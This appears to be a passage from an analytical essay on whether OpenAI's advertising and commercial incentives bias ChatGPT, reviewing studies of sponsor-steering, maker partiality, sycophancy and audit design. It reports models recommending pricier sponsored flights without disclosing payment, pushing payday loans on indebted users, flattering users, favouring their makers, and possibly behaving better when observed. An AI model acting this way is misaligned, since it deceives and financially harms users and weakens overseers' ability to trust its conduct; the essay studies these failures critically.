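OpenAI presents the GPT-4o episode as a mistake in training, and good evidence supports this. The company withdrew the update within days, even though testers had liked it, and published an unusually detailed account of its failures. It treated sycophancy as a departure from the Spec rather than redefining it as friendliness. In March 2026 it removed another behavior that might have kept people talking.

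A company following its commercial interests could have done the same. By the end of that April weekend, the flattery had become embarrassing, and businesses that pay for reliable work have little use for a chatbot that praises everything. Withdrawing the update protected OpenAI's reputation as well as its users. The launch is harder to explain as a purely technical error, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than a warning from its own experts.

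The two explanations are also compatible, because A/B tests filter out some mistakes more than others. If training goes wrong in random directions, some candidate models will be too cold and others too flattering. People dislike the cold ones and use them less, so OpenAI would reject those before release and let the flattering ones through. The mistakes that reach the public would then mostly be ones that increase usage, even though nobody planned them. This seems to me the most likely explanation of what happened in April 2025.

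On that account, the Spec is useful but limited. It gave OpenAI a reason to call the flattery a fault, and users can cite it when they complain. But it describes how a model should behave, and the decisive step was a choice between candidate models. A rule for that choice would have to specify how much weight OpenAI may give to return visits when they conflict with its testers' judgement. The company's promise to block launches despite good A/B results is a step towards such a rule, but it made that promise in a blog post and did not specify how strong the testers' objections would have to be.

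OpenAI's launch records would be the best evidence of how much the incentive matters. They would show how often the company has rejected a model that raised return visits because it did worse on honesty, and how often it has released one that lowered return visits. The April launch looks like an exception if OpenAI has regularly accepted lower usage to get better answers, but if it has done so only after public complaints, the incentive explains more of the launch than the errors do.

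OpenAI could run an experiment to test how training on user feedback affects a model's answers. It could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from user ratings and choices, give them to random groups of users for several months, and compare accuracy, flattery and return visits. It would also need to ask users later whether the advice had worked out. If the copy trained on feedback gave better advice and brought people back more often, return visits would be a fair guide to how much users benefit. If it brought people back more often but gave worse advice, OpenAI would be gaining from answers that harm its users, whether or not it intended to.

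## Do models keep commercial interests out of their answers when tested?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see how it trains or chooses its models, but they can test the finished ones. They have told models to favor a sponsor, asked models about the companies that made them, and watched people shop with a chatbot that promoted products to them. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

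### A travel assistant with sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as a travel site's booking assistant. The system prompt named a few airlines that paid the site extra commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise them. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much.

The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They also varied whether the customer seemed well-off or poor and how much the model reasoned before answering. They ran 100 trials for each combination.

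Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recommended it in 50% of trials, compared with 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of the well-off customers and 49% of the poorer ones.

In a second experiment, the customer asked the model to book a flight they had already chosen, from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The model could book it or bring up the sponsor's alternative. The table shows the lowest and highest rates for three OpenAI models across the different customers and reasoning levels. The last three rows cover only the answers that mentioned the sponsor's flight. GPT-4o judged how the model had described it.

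| What the model did | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brought up the sponsor's flight | 81–94% | 51–88% | 66–92% |
| Described it more favorably than the customer's choice | 18–51% | 4–12% | 33–47% |
| Left out the price | 0–9% | 1–5% | 9–68% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship | 81–99% | 87–98% | 29–56% |

Wu and colleagues found no false statements by any model about either flight. GPT-5.1 also nearly always gave the price, so a customer could see that the alternative cost more. But it rarely disclosed that the airline was paying for the mention, and did so less often than the older GPT-4o. Customers who don't know about the payment have less reason to doubt the suggestion.

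The final experiment tested two other kinds of sponsor. When a user asked for help with a maths problem, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini solved it and never mentioned the sponsors, which were tutoring services. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned them in 47% of its answers. The OpenAI models did much worse when the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". GPT-5.1 suggested them in 71% of its answers, and GPT-5 Mini in 100% when it did little reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them.

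### What the results mean under the Spec

Much of this behaviour is compatible with the Model Spec, which lets a developer such as the travel site tell its assistant what to promote, as in the Acme example.

Promoting the payday loans is harder to defend, because the developer had allowed promotion only where it helped the user, and a predatory loan rarely helps someone who is already in debt. In most of its answers, GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have misjudged the user's interest, ignored the condition or given too much weight to the word "promote".

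Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest, only in the company's interest, or equally in both. Most models shifted in the expected direction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor much more often under almost every version, often in over 90% of trials even when the prompt told them to serve only the customer. Obedience can't explain this result, and the researchers don't offer an explanation. A travel site that told one of these models to serve only the customer could have made matters worse, and would have found out only by testing.

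The experiments also give some evidence on whether models pursue revenue for its own sake. Wu and colleagues varied the site's commission from 1 to 20 percent and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. If models were pursuing revenue for the site, they should have recommended the sponsor more often at higher commissions, but most responded less consistently to the commission than to how the purchase would affect the customer. This fits models following a suggestion to promote the sponsor better than it fits models having adopted profit as a goal. The evidence is weak, though, because many models already recommended the sponsor so often at 1 percent that the rate had little room to rise.

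All of these results depend on someone giving the model a sponsor. They show that OpenAI's models can put a seller ahead of a customer, often after only a mild suggestion in a system prompt. They don't show that ChatGPT receives such suggestions, and OpenAI has promised that it won't. The results make that promise more important, because the tested models would have done little to protect users if OpenAI had broken it.

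### Repeating the test

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. GPT-4o recommended the sponsor's flight in 45% of trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 61%, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 48%.

They also found that the rates depend heavily on which AI model judges the answers. Given the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsor, gpt-oss-120b 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%. A difference of a few points between two models in this kind of study may therefore mean nothing, although the effect appeared with all three judges.

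Maier and colleagues report that both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in 200 out of 200 trials. This is their most alarming figure, but it needs more caution because they counted any answer that contained certain words, including "payday loan", as promotion. An answer that warned the user to avoid payday loans would therefore count. The researchers read 30 random answers and estimated that the error rate was below 2%, but even if they found no errors in those 30, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

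The remedy in the paper's title is to ask for a neutral comparison table. When users did this, the two OpenAI models stopped recommending the sponsor altogether, and the open-weight models' average rate of recommending it fell from 47% to 1%. However, the request also told the model to "pick the cheapest acceptable one", and the sponsor's flight was never the cheapest, so the table itself may have contributed little. When users only asked the model to act as an independent travel adviser, they still got the sponsor's flight in 6% of trials with GPT-4o, 27% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% on average with the open-weight models. That request is closer to what an ordinary person might write, since people who already know they want the cheapest flight have little need for advice.

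A seller can also influence a model without access to its instructions. *CAVEAT* (2026), a September study of AI agents that shop on someone's behalf, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run in a "low" configuration, presumably with little reasoning. The model bought the best product every time in a neutral shop, but only 63% of the time in a shop with sponsored placements. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised the number of times the model bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60 attempts.

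Nobody had told GPT-5.6 Sol to favor sponsors, so the bias came from the shop's layout. The model chose products poorly, and the Spec's bans on agendas and upselling don't cover that. The effect on the customer could still be the same as if the model had favored sponsors deliberately, and a customer who lets an agent complete the purchase may never see the better product.

### Do models favor their own makers?

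A model may have a conflict of interest even without a sponsor, because it can favor the company that made it. *DarkBench* (2025), an early test of manipulative design in chatbots, included "brand bias" prompts to compare various language models, name the most advanced one, or rate the model's own abilities against the competition.

The answers to these questions are hard to interpret. A model that names its own maker's product as the most advanced may be biased or correct, so a researcher needs an independent measure of what a fair answer would be.

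For *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 prompts included requests for a summary, questions about how a story reflected on the chief executive, and a question from a subscriber who was considering a boycott. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its content, tone and completeness. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main tests.

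The researchers define partiality as how much more favorably a company's models discuss that company after accounting for other effects. OpenAI's scandals might be milder than xAI's, in which case every model should discuss them more favorably. OpenAI's models might also be more favorable about everyone. The researchers' statistical model subtracts both effects, along with differences between prompts and judges. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 would mean that a model was as favorable as possible about its maker and as harsh as possible about everyone else.

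| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

OpenAI's figure is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It amounts to about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, too little to notice in a single conversation. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, scored 0.031, almost the same as GPT-4o at 0.032.

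A test based on the Spec's example about criticising OpenAI would miss this kind of tilt, because the failure in that example is a refusal. The few refusals in this experiment all came from Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models discussed OpenAI's scandals when asked, but slightly more gently than they should have. The GPT-5.5 answer most favorable to OpenAI that the researchers found was a reply to a user who had shared a blog post about an OpenAI model inventing grades for medical residency applicants. GPT-5.5 advised the user not to "materially reduce your use of OpenAI" because of the post, and argued that the post didn't support its own headline. A reader who saw only that answer might find it reasonable.

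Finke and Casper couldn't determine the cause. A company might train its models to protect it, or do so by accident, for example by training on documents in which employees speak well of their employer. A model might also develop the tendency by itself. The researchers suggest that the Spec's request to consider "OpenAI's broader goals" could have contributed by accident, though they have no direct evidence for this.

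Telling a model its identity may also bias it toward its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers gave models true or false identities and measured their attitudes to AI companies. The models favored whichever company matched the identity they had been given. A chatbot usually needs its name and maker to answer basic questions about itself, so OpenAI might unintentionally create a slight bias toward itself by supplying them.

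A public promise of neutrality didn't predict impartial answers. Finke and Casper found no public statements from Google or Alibaba about conflicts of interest in their models, yet neither company's models showed partiality. OpenAI's models did, although its Spec bans selective emphasis in pursuit of an agenda. Seven companies are too few to support a general conclusion about such promises, but the finding is a reason to measure how a model behaves instead of assuming that it follows the company's published rules.

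Another test found no bias in OpenAI's models. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with or without an AI company tagged in it. The models then estimated the probability that large language models would lead to AGI by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google.

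The two results for GPT-5.5 can both be true, because a slight preference would show more easily in the tone, emphasis and omissions of a discussion of a scandal than in a forecast, which is a single number. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Finke and Casper noticed that, for each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. They thought this could reflect either real improvement or better behaviour under observation.

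In that experiment, Anthropic's newer models sometimes mentioned that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to treat their analysis with suspicion, which OpenAI's models never did. Finke and Casper think other companies should consider training their models to do the same, and that OpenAI could add a statement to the Spec requiring impartiality towards OpenAI itself.

### What OpenAI's own tests cover

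OpenAI checks its models against the Spec with a suite of 596 short conversations, which Guo and Wolfe introduced in March 2026. The suite covers 225 "focus areas", each based on an important clause, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. For text conversations, it covers every section of the Spec, so it should include something on "No other objectives". But that section isn't only about revenue, and Guo and Wolfe don't report how many prompts, if any, concern upselling or self-promotion, or give a separate score for those topics.

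The suite probably has few prompts that test commercial interests. It averages fewer than three per focus area, so a clause on upselling might have two or three. A model that pushes the paid plan in one conversation out of ten would still have a 73% chance of passing three independent prompts.

The grading is also too coarse to detect a slight bias. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and OpenAI takes the median. Only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. A model that recommended ChatGPT Plus a little too warmly could score 6 instead of 7 and still be counted as compliant.

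Finke and Casper checked whether their AI judges graded answers more leniently when those answers favored the judges' own makers, and found no sign of it for OpenAI or any other company. That is reassuring evidence so far about using an OpenAI model to grade answers about OpenAI products. However, the judges weren't told which model wrote each answer, and the answers discussed scandals, which is a different task from recommending a subscription.

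By this measure, GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI warns against taking the totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often each situation occurs. The totals also don't show whether a model follows the commercial clauses, since it could fail every upselling prompt and still score 87%.

OpenAI could turn its existing upselling example into a much more detailed test. It could write profiles of several hundred users with different budgets and needs, decide in advance which plan suits each one, and ask the model for advice. It could then repeat the test with a competitor's name in place of ChatGPT's, keeping the prices and features the same. If the model recommended the paid plan more often when OpenAI was the seller, the difference would measure how much the conflict of interest affects its advice.

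### Do people notice, and do they choose differently?

A slanted answer does less damage if people can recognise it. Researchers first studied whether people can do so before ChatGPT carried any ads, using chatbots they had built themselves. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), they prompted a language model to work personalised ads into its answers and studied how people perceived them. Serving ads lowered the model's performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so users wouldn't necessarily notice the advertising from a drop in quality. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of advertising on AI platforms, summarises the finding that people can miss a sponsored recommendation inside an answer even when the chatbot discloses it.

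Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured which books people chose. They had 2,012 American e-book readers each pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

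| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

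The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. Most people didn't notice any bias. Among those whose chatbot openly tried to persuade them, only 22% reported bias, though most of those who did could say which books it had favored.

The sales technique helps explain why. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly all conversations, which may be why praise didn't predict whether people chose one. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot also warned about the alternatives or described them flatly. Shoppers can't easily notice that a book they never seriously considered got a dull description.

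The labels seem to have done little, but the study doesn't prove that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues found a drop of 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Based on their standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also recruited the two groups separately, running the version with labels in February, a few weeks after the version without them. The labelled group's low detection score is also hard to interpret, because some participants may have seen the labels but not thought of a disclosed promotion as bias.

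The study also doesn't show that the persuaded shoppers ended up worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average. When participants could trade their book for $1, the persuaded ones kept it about as often as everyone else. About 5% of them changed their minds after learning about the experiment. The same influence could cost people a lot more when they choose a loan or a laptop, because the sponsor's product may be much worse than the alternative.

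ChatGPT's ordinary ads, which appear under the answer, are more like the neutral chatbot than the persuasive ones. The increase with the neutral chatbot was modest, and the difference from the search page wasn't significant. The results on persuasion would apply to ChatGPT's own answers only if OpenAI broke its promise of answer independence. They apply more directly to Sponsored Agents, since an advertiser's chatbot is meant to sell. A person who deliberately clicks on an ad probably expects a sales pitch, but the participants who saw a warning and labels had reason to expect one too.

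The study also helps in judging OpenAI's report that its own ad test had no effect on trust. Participants who used a chatbot, including one that was steering them, were more satisfied than those who used the search page, so a company that tracked only satisfaction scores would not have detected a problem.

### How to audit live answers

No independent researcher appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's live answers with and without ads. The laboratory studies can't substitute for one because the researchers supplied the sponsor themselves. An auditor would have to test whether the real product's recommendations change when ads are on.

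*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) investigated advertising to minors on TikTok with pairs of automated accounts that behaved alike. One account in each pair belonged to a fictional teenager of 16 or 17 and the other to an adult of 20 or 21, so the researchers could attribute differences in ads to age. An auditor could test ChatGPT in the same way, using pairs of Free accounts that differ only in whether ads are switched on. Comparing Free with Plus would be less useful because the two plans offer different models.

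The auditor would turn off memory on both accounts, one with ads and one without, and use them to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions at the same time, from the same place. The auditor would record which companies were advertising in each category, then delete the ads from the saved pages so that scorers couldn't tell which account each answer came from. The main result would be how often ChatGPT's first recommendation was a current advertiser. The ad-free account is more restricted, so the questions would have to be limited to what it can do.

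A test could easily find a large bias but not a small one. The table shows roughly how many answers are needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, assuming all answers are independent.

| Increase in recommendations of advertisers | If the normal rate is 20% | If the normal rate is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 290 | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 1,560 |
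| 2 points | 6,500 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 39,200 |

Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group to detect a shift of about 10 points, which agrees with the first row. OpenAI would have little reason to risk its reputation on a bias that large, because anyone could expose it with a few hundred questions. A shift of 2 points would be much harder to detect, but across hundreds of millions of users it could still be worth a lot to an advertiser.

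In practice the auditor would need more answers than this, because answers from the same account aren't fully independent. For instance, OpenAI might have put that account in a trial of a new model. If each account asked 50 questions and its answers had a correlation of 0.01, the auditor would need about 9,700 answers in each group, from nearly 200 accounts, instead of the 6,500 in the table. Asking many different questions would also be better than repeating a few, since ten questions about running shoes would provide little evidence about how the model answers questions about mortgages.

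The auditor should also compare two groups of accounts with identical settings to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary for reasons unrelated to ads. The audit would have to be quick, because OpenAI updates its models often. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences in language models, describes its sample as "a dated specimen" of models as companies served them over eleven days in the autumn of 2026.

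Paired accounts would miss a bias trained into the model for everyone. To look for one, the auditor could record ChatGPT's recommendations every week and check whether a brand moves up after it starts advertising, compared with similar brands that don't advertise. The main difficulty would be timing, because companies often buy ads when they launch a product, and a launch also brings reviews and news coverage that could legitimately improve a brand's position. The most informative brands would be those that started advertising in a month when nothing else about them had changed.

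## Does OpenAI have good reason to keep these promises?

An auditor could detect a large bias towards advertisers in ChatGPT's answers fairly cheaply, but would struggle to detect a small one. Until someone runs such an audit, people who rely on OpenAI's promise of answer independence have to ask whether the company would gain by breaking it. Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

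### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose OpenAI could earn extra money by slanting ChatGPT's answers, and call that gain G. If people found out, it would lose users and contracts, and might face legal penalties. Call that loss L, and the chance of discovery p. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise as long as

G < p × L

If slanted recommendations brought in an extra $1 billion a year and exposure cost $20 billion (both figures are invented), honesty would be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure in a year was above 5%. At 10%, the expected loss would be $2 billion, twice the gain. At 2%, it would be only $400 million, and the company would make more money by slanting its recommendations.

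Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, and the company may not know them either, but the formula still helps sort the arguments. People who say users would leave are arguing that L is large, those who say nobody can check the answers are arguing that p is small, and those who worry about where the advertising business is heading expect G to grow.

The formula leaves out conscience, which may matter a lot to the people who build ChatGPT. It also treats the company as one person, but a manager with a quarterly sales target might care more about this year's gain than about a loss the company would suffer after he left.

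Even without an audit, any of the engineers needed to build a deliberate scheme to favor advertisers could expose it by talking to a reporter. Dozens of current and former employees talked to the New York Times about GPT-4o, so such a scheme would probably not stay secret for long.

### Why a small bias is harder to deter

A company can also bias its answers only slightly. As a bias shrinks, the income from it falls roughly in proportion, but the chance of detection falls faster, because an auditor needs about four times as many answers to detect a shift half the size. The table uses illustrative numbers. A 10-point shift towards advertisers earns $1 billion a year and has a 20% chance of exposure, that chance falls with the square of the shift, and exposure costs $20 billion whatever the size of the shift.

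| Shift towards advertisers | Gain | Chance of exposure | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | $1 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
| 5 points | $500 million | 5% | $1 billion |
| 2 points | $200 million | 0.8% | $160 million |
| 1 point | $100 million | 0.2% | $40 million |

With these figures, cheating is profitable only if the shift is below 2.5 points. Other figures would change the threshold, but some shift will be small enough to be profitable as long as the chance of exposure shrinks faster than the gain. The loss from exposure would probably be smaller too, because OpenAI could plausibly blame a one-point shift on a training error.

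CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest clinic, makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. It calls OpenAI's promise "a marketing pitch, not an obligation" and argues that a service funded by advertising keeps its quality only as high as it must to avoid driving users away.

A bias that grows slowly is even harder to detect. An auditor who compared this month's answers with last month's would see almost no change, and the older models that could serve as a baseline may no longer be available. Employees might have nothing to leak either, because each step could look like an ordinary product improvement. The technology writer M.G. Siegler imagined one such step, in which Apple sponsors ChatGPT's answer to a question about phones but can only check its accuracy. A later version might let the sponsor suggest which facts to include.

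### The case for trusting OpenAI

OpenAI's executives argue that the company would lose too much by breaking these promises. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, wrote in the January 2026 post setting out the advertising principles that users need to trust that answers are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". People use the same ChatGPT for shopping, homework and legal questions, so someone who learned that a hotel had paid for a recommendation would have reason to doubt what ChatGPT told them about their lease.

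Sam Altman appealed more bluntly to self-interest. In a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would never slip ads into answers because "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that." A sceptic can accept this argument without believing that Altman is a good person.

OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to postpone advertising gives him some support. According to PPC Land, the company also delayed a shopping agent and other projects. OpenAI was evidently worried enough about the quality of its main product to postpone new income. But it announced its advertising plans only about six weeks later.

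Users can switch to another chatbot in a minute, although those with years of saved chats and memories would give something up. But they can only leave over a bias they have noticed. Competition therefore increases what OpenAI would lose if a bias were exposed, without making exposure more likely. It protects users much better against blatant advertising than against a slight bias.

Simo also wrote that OpenAI's long-term focus was on products that people and businesses value enough to pay for, and that its enterprise and subscription businesses were already strong. Asad Awan of the ad business made a similar point on an OpenAI podcast, according to a summary on the website Stellar Moments. Asked whether the separation between the model and the ads might erode, he said that everything OpenAI sells depends on trust and that the company has several sources of revenue.

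This argument is good but incomplete, because business income protects free users only to the extent that businesses would punish OpenAI for mistreating those users. A bank that pays for ChatGPT for its staff might cancel if it learned that OpenAI had lied to consumers. But it might also stay, since its own version carries no ads and its staff mostly ask about unrelated things.

The other main argument is that ads let people who can't pay for ChatGPT use it. Altman wrote that OpenAI needs to bring AI to "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a subscription-funded newsletter about technology businesses, made the same case in January 2026 in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. He said that advertising gives poor people the same product that rich people get, and that this matters especially for AI because free versions are so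 much worse than paid ones.

Access is a reason to have ads, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI will keep them out of the answers. Thompson himself called OpenAI's planned format "terrible". He said that when an ad matches the conversation, users will suspect a connection between the ad and the answer. He would prefer ads based on a broad profile of the user, as on Instagram, rather than on the question.

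Thompson's proposal would make the promise easier to keep. If the ad under a soup recipe is for headphones, OpenAI can't sell more headphones by changing the recipe. But OpenAI would have to learn much more about each person, probably from conversations they regard as private. John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, objected that people find very accurate ads disturbing. Thompson replied that most people don't care and would rather see ads than pay.

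Thompson also thinks Google never needs to put ads in its chatbot, Gemini, because it can use what it learns there to choose ads for YouTube and its search engine. He said OpenAI has only ChatGPT to put ads in. If he is right, ChatGPT's users will have a well-funded alternative without ads. OpenAI would then have more to lose from a scandal, but it would also have to earn all its advertising income from the conversations it has promised to protect.

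### The case for doubt

The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the American ad test began. She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She then published an essay in the New York Times titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made ..." (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

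In the text that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig concedes that ads aren't immoral, that AI is expensive to run, and that the first ads will probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worries about later versions because she thinks the advertising business will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She also thinks people told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda.

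Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but it later abolished the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes it presented as giving users more control. She attributes this gradual retreat to an advertising business that rewarded engagement.

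Facebook kept most of its users anyway, which suggests a company can lose less from a broken promise than Altman assumes. But people stayed on Facebook partly because their friends were there. ChatGPT works just as well for someone whose friends all use a competitor, so its users can leave more easily.

Hitzig's essay is mainly a forecast. She doesn't claim to have seen OpenAI slant an answer, and she relies on press reports for her statement that the company already optimises for daily users. By November 2026 OpenAI had relaxed several of its original limits on where ads appear, as she might have expected, but nobody had shown that ads had changed ChatGPT's answers.

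Two weeks before she resigned, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raised related objections in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The centre recalled that Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. It attributed his change of mind to money, citing a report that internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. It argued that users without access to OpenAI's training data and methods can't tell whether the company has subtly adjusted an answer. It also doubted that advertisers would stay content with ads in a labelled box when ChatGPT's main attraction is the conversation.

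The centre says ChatGPT's ads fit a pattern that the writer Cory Doctorow calls enshittification. A platform first attracts users with a good service, then favors its business customers, and finally tries to get more money out of its users. The pattern depends on users finding it hard to leave by the time the service gets worse. OpenAI's losses could make it either more or less likely to keep its promises, because a company that needs money has a stronger reason to please advertisers but would also be hurt more by losing subscribers or frightening investors.

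*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) traces the commercial pressure to before the ads. According to the article, OpenAI set off a race to collect data on people's online behavior when it launched ChatGPT Search in late 2024 and its Atlas browser a year later.

These critics all argue that a company's incentives change after it makes a promise. In January 2026 OpenAI had no advertisers in ChatGPT, so it gave up no existing income by promising to keep advertisers out of the answers. It now has tens of thousands of advertisers, staff whose job is to serve them, and a 2030 revenue goal a hundred times its August rate.

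Suppose, again only for illustration, that slanted answers would raise advertising income by 10% and that exposure would cost OpenAI $20 billion. If OpenAI earned $1 billion a year from ads, the gain would be $100 million, and any chance of exposure above 0.5% would be enough to deter it. At $100 billion a year, the gain would be $10 billion and the chance would have to exceed 50%.

That calculation is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because it ignores that a larger company also has more to lose. If the loss from exposure grew as fast as advertising income, the threshold would stay at 0.5%. The critics' argument works only if the gain grows faster than the loss, which could happen if ads became a larger share of OpenAI's income or users became more dependent on ChatGPT.

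ChatGPT's advertising income has plenty of room to grow. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, an analysis with sponsors from the advertising technology industry, estimates that ChatGPT earns less than $1 a year from ads per weekly user. Google's search business took in $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Hitzig proposes three ways to change the incentives. Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for could pay a surcharge that funds free access. A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over which conversations OpenAI uses for advertising and over what counts as a material change of policy. Users could put their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to serve them, as members of the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA do. The surcharge is the only proposal that would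 reduce OpenAI's reliance on advertisers. The other two mainly protect data, though a board with power over policy changes could also stop OpenAI from quietly narrowing the promise about answers.

### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements users hadn't asked for.

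Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would have a reason to consider whether it could sell something. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would encourage a company to get people to stay longer and return more often. It added that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Hitzig made the same argument a week later.

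A Super Bowl ad campaign presented the pledge to consumers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) lists its four spots as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation". In one, a young man asks a personal trainer how to get a six-pack. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then recommends a brand of insoles and offers a discount code. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Forrester noted that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had been carrying ads for some time.

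Altman called the spots funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important advertising principle forbids what the trainer does. He was right about the announced product. The spots never name ChatGPT, and Anthropic could defend them as a forecast of where advertising leads. But they appeared just as ChatGPT was about to introduce ads, so many viewers would have thought they described it.

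Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. Hitzig noted that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. The difference in size explains why OpenAI wants ads and Anthropic can do without them, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's answers will stay independent.

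Anthropic had commercial reasons for pledging to keep Claude ad-free. It earns its money from enterprise contracts and subscriptions, so it gave up little existing income and gained a selling point. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that ads could become the main difference between AI brands. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the marketing professor Scott Galloway called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial a "seminal moment" in its rivalry with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) said the commercial marked a shift from competing on model performance to competing on brand and trust.

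A company can make a credible promise even when it has a financial interest in breaking it. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, and any user who saw a sponsored link beside a conversation could take a screenshot, so a violation would almost certainly be exposed. OpenAI's promise is much harder to check because it allows ads and rules out only their influence on ChatGPT's answers.

Anthropic's promise is easy to verify, unlike OpenAI's, but it is weaker in another way because Anthropic may withdraw it. The company wrote that it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to "revisit this approach", whereas OpenAI lists the independence of ChatGPT's answers among the things that "will always remain true". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* assumes that Anthropic will one day have ads in some product, though perhaps not in Claude.

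A company can also have a conflict of interest without showing ads. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases for people who ask it to, and its pledge doesn't cover whether sellers may pay Anthropic a commission. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so it gains when Claude speaks well of them.

### The precedent of search engines

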